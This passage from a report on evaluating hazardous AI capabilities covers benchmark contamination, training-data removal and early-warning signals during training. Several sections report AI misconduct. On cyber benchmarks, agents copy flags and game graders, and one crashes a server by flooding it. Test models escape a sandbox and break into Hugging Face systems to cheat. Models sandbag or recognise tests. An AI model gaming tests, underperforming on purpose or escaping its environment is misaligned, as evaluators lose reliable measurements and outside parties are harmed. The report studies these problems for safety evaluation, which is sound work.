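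The live results therefore support a lower estimate of what these models could do on new challenges, but they don't show how much of the difference came from recall. A better comparison would test models on old and new challenges that human competitors found equally hard, with the new challenges appearing only after the models' training ended.

### Answers found during the test

A model can find a solution during the test instead of remembering it. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its success rate on the older challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. The gain was about 62 solutions, so cheating could account for most or all of it.

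CAISI searched its own evaluation logs for similar behaviour. A language model flagged suspicious cases, and people checked the successful ones. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from grader gaming. In solution contamination, a model gets information during the test about the answer that it shouldn't have. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task. Solution contamination can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, so checking the training data won't rule it out.

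On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so in one. It also found a flag left in a configuration file that the models could read. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, o3 looked up later versions of the code on two of 498 tasks. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the fault.

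The grader gaming on CVE-Bench is particularly relevant to hazardous capabilities. In this benchmark, a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server, and the marking program checks whether the server shows a particular effect, such as no longer responding. GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to make one server stop responding, but instead flooded the server with data until it failed. CAISI found that several other models also produced the required effect without using the intended flaw.

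Such a solution would be invalid in a mathematics test. Here it is a poor measure of the skill the evaluators wanted to test, but it still took down the server. To judge the danger, they need to read the log as well as the score and work out whether the same trick would succeed against a properly defended system.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. Attempts were much more common. All 14 models in its Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, though none guessed correctly. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have gone much further in their attempts to cheat.

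In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their answers therefore could not show whether they were able to do the set tasks, though the break-in was far better evidence of hacking ability than the test could have provided.

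### Removing hacking material from training

Another way to test for recall is to train a model without the relevant material and measure what it can still do. This resembles counterfactual memorisation, but removes a whole subject instead of a single document. If the score stays high, the ability can't depend mainly on the removed material. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost either memorised answers or the chance to learn a general method.

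Moonshot made such a comparison before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during its later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

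Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, allowing three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The released version therefore kept more than four-fifths of the uncut version's gain over K3.

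The 9.5-point drop is hard to interpret because the test seems to have been very small. The three scores match 19, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21, and the 85.7% that Moonshot reported for a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, matches 18. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer without the data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

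Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If every task were equally hard, a 90.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts would mean succeeding on about 54% of single attempts, and 81% would mean about 43%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the removal may have made the model noticeably less reliable without greatly changing what it could eventually do.

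The experiment also doesn't show that a model can learn to hack without reading about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, and the filter apparently applied only to that later training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had learned something about security. General coding practice may have taught K3.1 Pro to use that knowledge more effectively. The filter may also have missed some relevant material.

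Recall of specific solutions is a less likely explanation for the remaining 81%, because the flaws had only recently become public. It is still possible, because Moonshot's account, as Maier describes it, doesn't establish that all the disclosures came after the training data was collected. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are stronger evidence of practical ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, though neither model completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro could hardly have memorised solutions to networks that AISI had only just introduced.

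A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch, one with security material and one without, then test both on many flaws discovered after training. That would be very expensive for a model of this size. Even then, a low score would apply only to the model as released. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on some of the missing data and recovered a modest version of one of the abilities the omission was meant to prevent.

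## Detecting a new hazardous capability while training is under way

For some hazards, a test at the end of training comes too late. Most misuse requires many people to have access to a model, so a developer who finds the problem after training can still deal with it before release. But a model that can carry out cyberattacks is dangerous as soon as somebody steals its weights, and a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do damage inside the company training it. In these cases the developer needs to detect the capability during training, early enough to tighten security, restrict access or stop the run.

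### When developers test

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes common practice among members. Developers first decide which training runs to watch. Some skip the full assessment for runs that use less than a certain amount of computation, unless the model is specialised, for example in biological sequences.

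In the training runs they monitor, developers can use quick automated measurements called leading indicators, such as scores on general benchmarks and the model's loss on scientific text. They can run more thorough tests when a result is far above the pattern of earlier models. They can also do this when a result is unexpectedly low, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. If the tests confirm a dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen security for the rest of the run. Some companies have begun to build dashboards that show these indicators in real time, but the Forum says this is not yet established practice.

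Automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of a specific ability that experts consider a bottleneck to serious harm take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The Forum also warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early checkpoint that has not been fine-tuned.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any it has already analysed. Those 30 days begin only once Anthropic has recognised the risk, so the deadline speeds up disclosure but does not help the company detect the risk sooner.

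Earlier frameworks tied testing to the progress of training. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of one after every sixfold increase.

### A jump between two tests

With a fourfold interval between tests, a model tested a quarter of the way through a run isn't due for another test until the end, so three-quarters of the training happens in between. With a sixfold interval, the gap can be five-sixths of the run.

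Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed making automated tests exponentially more frequent once training passes 10²² operations, and stopping training automatically if the scores jump.

More frequent tests help only up to a point. Suppose a developer tests on days 30 and 60 of a run and needs 14 days to get a result. The model gains a hazardous ability on day 33. The day-30 test finds nothing, the day-60 test finds the ability, and the developer learns of it on day 74, by which time the model has had it for 41 days. If a jump is equally likely at any time, the average delay is half the interval between tests plus the 14 days:

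| Days between tests | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 days | 44 days |
| 10 | 19 days | 24 days |
| 1 | 14.5 days | 15 days |

With daily tests, nearly all the delay in detecting a hazardous capability comes from the time each test takes. A faster test would shorten the delay, as would a signal that appeared before the capability did.

The example also assumes that the model keeps the ability once it has it. With reversals like OLMo3's, evaluators could test a checkpoint where the ability happens not to show.

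### What the overall loss can reveal

The easiest leading indicator to obtain is the loss, which developers measure anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models after their first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

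In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability that the models typically give to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and has risen by about 17% a year in the second. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

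A change of that size is a good reason to test more carefully, but the loss can fail to reflect large gains in ability. Mowshowitz points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit on the loss would therefore miss hacking skill gained through reinforcement learning, which Moonshot identified as one source of that skill in its own model.

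The loss also does not show which abilities a model has gained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to OpenAI's graph, saying nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think loss limits would be useful but less so than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game them. Pachocki's own post lists the gap between loss and evaluations people can act on as one of the proposal's difficulties.

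The Forum suggests measuring loss on biology or security texts, which narrows the measurement to one subject. But this loss still measures how well a model predicts text about a task, and that can improve without the model becoming able to do the task.

### Losses that move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a more specific signal in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). They reasoned that a new skill should affect many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to move together. When a model memorises a single example, only the loss on that example should move.

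The method has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of *n* examples, called the probe set.
2. Record the loss on each example at regular intervals during training. Keep only the most recent records, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. This is the sliding window.
3. For every pair of examples *i* and *j*, calculate the covariance of their losses within the window:
 *C*ᵢⱼ = average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ − ℓ̄ⱼ)
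 Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and ℓ̄ᵢ is its average over the window. The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this table of covariances. Each one measures the strength of one pattern of movement, and the matching eigenvector shows which examples take part in it.
5. Calculate the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity:
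 (1/*n*) Σ(λₖ − λ̄)²

The spectral heat capacity is low when the losses fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, because the eigenvalues are then all about the same. It rises when one pattern dominates, because that pattern's eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. The participation ratio, usually defined as (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², measures how many patterns are active.

Four examples are enough to see how this works. In the first three rows, the loss on each example has a variance of 1:

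| How the losses move | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| All together | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only one moves, with a variance of 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same eigenvalues, so the spectral heat capacity alone cannot distinguish a skill shared by four examples from one example that the model is memorising quickly. The eigenvectors can distinguish them, because all four examples contribute equally to the dominant pattern in the third row, while a single example accounts for all of it in the fourth. Rescaling the losses so that every example has the same variance would also help.

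Even when many losses move together, the model may not be learning a rule. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the model began to recall facts about many invented people at about the same time, because recalling them all depended on one retrieval circuit. That would probably raise the spectral heat capacity just as learning a new method of calculation would. A change in the learning rate or the training data could also move many losses at once, and so could a skill that the model is learning gradually.

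### Why some changes give notice

Hennick and Corlouer borrow their explanation of early warnings from physics. Picture a ball at the bottom of a bowl. If something nudges it a distance *x* from the bottom, it rolls back at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*,

where *k* is the curvature of the bowl. The time it takes to recover is proportional to 1/*k*, and if small random nudges continue, the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/*k*. Suppose the bowl slowly flattens until *k* falls from 1 to 0.1. The ball then takes ten times as long to recover, and its position varies ten times as much. Someone who could see only the ball would notice the change before the bowl became completely flat and the ball rolled away.

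Other changes come without such warning. A ball can sit in the left of two adjacent bowls while the right bowl gradually becomes the deeper one. Because the left bowl keeps its shape, the ball behaves normally until an unusually large nudge carries it over the edge. In some physical systems of this kind, a small patch of the new state forms first, as when a crystal begins to grow in a liquid. An observer who detects the patch has caught the change early, but after it began.

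Neural networks are not physical systems of this sort, and Hennick and Corlouer treat the comparison as loose. They expect both kinds of change to occur in training. In one kind of abrupt change, training finds a narrow direction in which the weights can move to reduce the loss. The first small movements in that direction affect many examples together, before the weights have moved far enough for the skill to work. A rise in spectral heat capacity would then mean that the change had started but had not yet affected test scores.

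They tested the method in four settings:

- deep linear networks, which are simple enough for theorists to work out how they learn
- grokking
- the formation of induction heads, the copying components described earlier
- emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

The signal worked in all four without special tuning. It also takes little compute, since it mainly requires running the model on the probe set at intervals.

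However, the researchers knew in every case that a change would happen, could find out when it had happened, and could choose examples that would reveal it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) criticises the work for not reporting how much notice the signal gives at a fixed false-alarm rate, and for not comparing the signal with simpler ones.

The choice of examples is a serious problem for unforeseen hazards. Suppose that the losses in a probe set all have a variance of 1, that *m* of the *n* examples depend on a new skill and move together, and that the rest move independently. The spectral heat capacity is then

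*m*(*m* − 1)/*n*.

With 1,000 examples, the correlation measure is 9.9 if 100 of them depend on the skill but only 0.09 if ten do. Measurement noise makes the second case undetectable, because chance correlations alone produce a value of about 10 when the window holds 100 independent records. The measure also cannot detect a skill that none of the examples depend on.

Developers can fill a probe set with examples related to hazards they already worry about, and a broad set might also catch a closely related hazard. But nobody will have written examples for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge that this limits any method for detecting changes of this kind, including their own.

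### Forecasting one known skill

Howe tried to forecast when models would learn induction, the kind of copying that induction heads carry out. Models first develop a simpler component that attends to the previous token, and induction builds on it. Howe used the formation of this component as the warning sign.

The main experiment trained 30 small transformers with the same settings but different random starts. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 updates. The alarm came a median of 975 updates earlier, about 15% of the training up to that point, and the order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the networks learned the skill. An alarm based on training loss predicted that order equally well but gave only 50 updates' notice, so in practice it detected the skill as it appeared.

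Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then applied the rule, without changing it, to new networks and predicted a range of 300 updates in which each would learn the skill. The prediction was right for all ten wider networks trained with sparser repetition, and for nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language.

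The next experiment was designed to trigger false alarms. It used a new language in which looking at the previous token was useful even to a network that could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten such networks. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the network's copying. A component that a skill needs may serve other purposes too, so its presence alone doesn't show that the skill is coming.

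Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the notice about 2.3 times as long in updates. As a share of training it was much steadier. Across 80 networks, the alarm typically came after 84.3% of the updates needed to learn the skill, which gives the forecast

time of the jump ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm.

If that ratio held for the jump on day 33 in the earlier example, the alarm would go off around day 28. The developer could start testing then instead of waiting until day 60, but a two-week assessment would still finish after the ability had appeared.

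Howe found no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn induction, once the rule included the second condition. With so few networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, a developer watching for 50 different abilities could expect four or five false alarms in a single training run.

The same order of events appears in public checkpoints of larger models. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 already had the component that attends to the previous token but could not yet do induction. At the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, the model could. The jump fell between two measurements, and the previous-token component was a sign of it at the earlier one.

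Howe says the results do not yet apply to the most advanced models. Researchers know what comes before induction, but not what comes before most worrying abilities. A developer usually trains a leading model once, so it has no similar runs to show how early the warning comes, and no comparable models without the ability to show how often the warning is false.

Signals that don't require knowledge of the mechanism were much less reliable. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one such signal first appeared to give 34,200 updates' notice. In a fresh test it raised false alarms, and it turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had made to the training procedure. This failure shows why the spectral heat capacity, a different signal, also needs testing on runs where no new skill appears. Total weight norm gave useful warnings in ordinary grokking runs, but no notice in the median run once Howe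 altered training so that the norm no longer tracked generalisation. A developer that changes its training methods between models could run into the same problem.

A signal may also fail to show whether a change is good or bad. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers trained a small image model on very small batches. Within 25 batches, an internal measurement distinguished this model from one trained normally, while the difference in loss was still within ordinary noise. The early difference predicted an improvement in how well the model grouped images.

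*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes that a model first acquires a general structure and that several narrower abilities then improve suddenly, often after a delay. If so, detecting the structure could give warning of all of those abilities. But the evidence comes from transformers trained on an artificial language, and the paper leaves open whether such structures can be found in large language models in time to make predictions.

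### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A model may have most of an ability before it answers any test question correctly, as the quiet features in binary addition showed. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on simple synthetic pictures that varied in features such as size and colour, leaving out some combinations. At first the models failed when asked for a missing combination in the ordinary way, but the researchers could already get correct pictures by changing how the models represented the request internally. Part of the later jump in the test score therefore came from the models learning to respond to ordinary requests.

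A test that uses only simple prompts can detect a hazardous ability later than the model acquired it. This is a risk because a determined user may find a better prompt than the testers did or, with access to the weights, fine-tune the model to bring out the ability.

Fine-tuning can also help forecast when an ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same effect on MMLU, where fine-tuning greatly reduced the computation needed to score above chance. Snell and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning, measured how far the point at which the ability appears moved, and extrapolated to a model without fine-tuning.

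Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ability appears at 1 unit of training computation with 10,000 practice examples, at 2 units with 1,000, and at 4 units with 100. Each tenfold cut in examples doubles the computation required. With ten examples, about as many as fit comfortably in a prompt, the ability should appear at around 8 units. A developer could make this forecast before any model showed the ability without fine-tuning.

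Snell and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems. In some cases, they correctly predicted from small models whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. This much notice is useful because it matches the interval in Anthropic's first policy. However, larger models were already known to succeed on these benchmarks. The method also predicts only the scale at which an ability appears, not the update at which it will appear within one run.

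Extra training can also reveal differences that scores don't show. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints had the same low score but improved by very different amounts when trained further. A developer could give a copy of each checkpoint a fixed amount of extra training and plot its new score next to the ordinary one. If the score after extra training began to rise while the ordinary score stayed flat, a good prompt would probably soon be enough to elicit the ability.

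The developer must know which task the model should practise and have suitable examples, so this method does not help with unforeseen abilities. It also involves deliberately making a copy of the model more dangerous, which requires strict security. Extensive practice may teach the ability instead of revealing it, so researchers would need to compare the result with the same practice on a weaker model.

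### When a model does worse than it can

Better prompts and fine-tuning can reveal an ability only if the model uses it during the test. A model may refuse a task because of its safety training, or deliberately do worse than it can, which evaluators call sandbagging. Either would lead testers to underestimate the model's abilities.

Recent models are also getting better at distinguishing tests of how they behave from tests of what they can do, often because something in the test looks fake. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust, although recognition does not by itself lower a score.

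Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

A plateau in a hazard score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is not using it, and a jump could mean only that the model has become more willing to answer. Measurements of the model's circuits depend less on its willingness, which is another reason to develop them. Presenting the same task in several ways also helps, because a large difference between the results shows that at least one of them understates the model's ability.

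### Gradual progress across a danger threshold

A gradual rise in a model's skill can abruptly change what that skill makes possible. Some people expect plenty of warning before a model becomes dangerous because AI has mostly improved gradually, but they may not get it.

Chess ratings give a simple example. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

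A program's expected score rises from 10% to 90% as its rating goes from 382 points below its opponent's to 382 points above. That takes about 15 years at a steady 50 points a year, or about 15 months at 50 points a month. A contest between an AI system and the people defending a network could shift in the same way. How abrupt the change seems depends on how quickly the system improves and how often anyone tests it.

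The change can be sharper when a task needs several abilities at once. Suppose a harmful plan has three parts, and a model succeeds at each of the first two 90% of the time but at the third only 1% of the time. If success at each part is independent, the whole plan works in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, of attempts. If the third ability then improves to 90%, the plan works 73% of the time, but tests of the first two abilities would show no change.

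The abilities could plausibly develop at different times, which would give researchers a chance to study each one before a model has them all. But a long wait for the last ability also gives the others more time to improve, and abilities that depend on general skill may develop close together. Automated AI research could further shorten the gaps between them by helping developers remove a model's remaining weaknesses.

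Gradual progress helps with detection if testers measure the right things. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are experimenting with partial credit and with dividing difficult tasks into their component skills. In the three-part example, the useful measurement is the success rate on the third part, which would have to pass through 5%, 20% and 50% before reaching 90%. A developer could set an alarm at one of the lower levels, early enough to leave time for a full assessment. It would still need to have identified the third part correctly and to know whether an attacker could do that part without the model.
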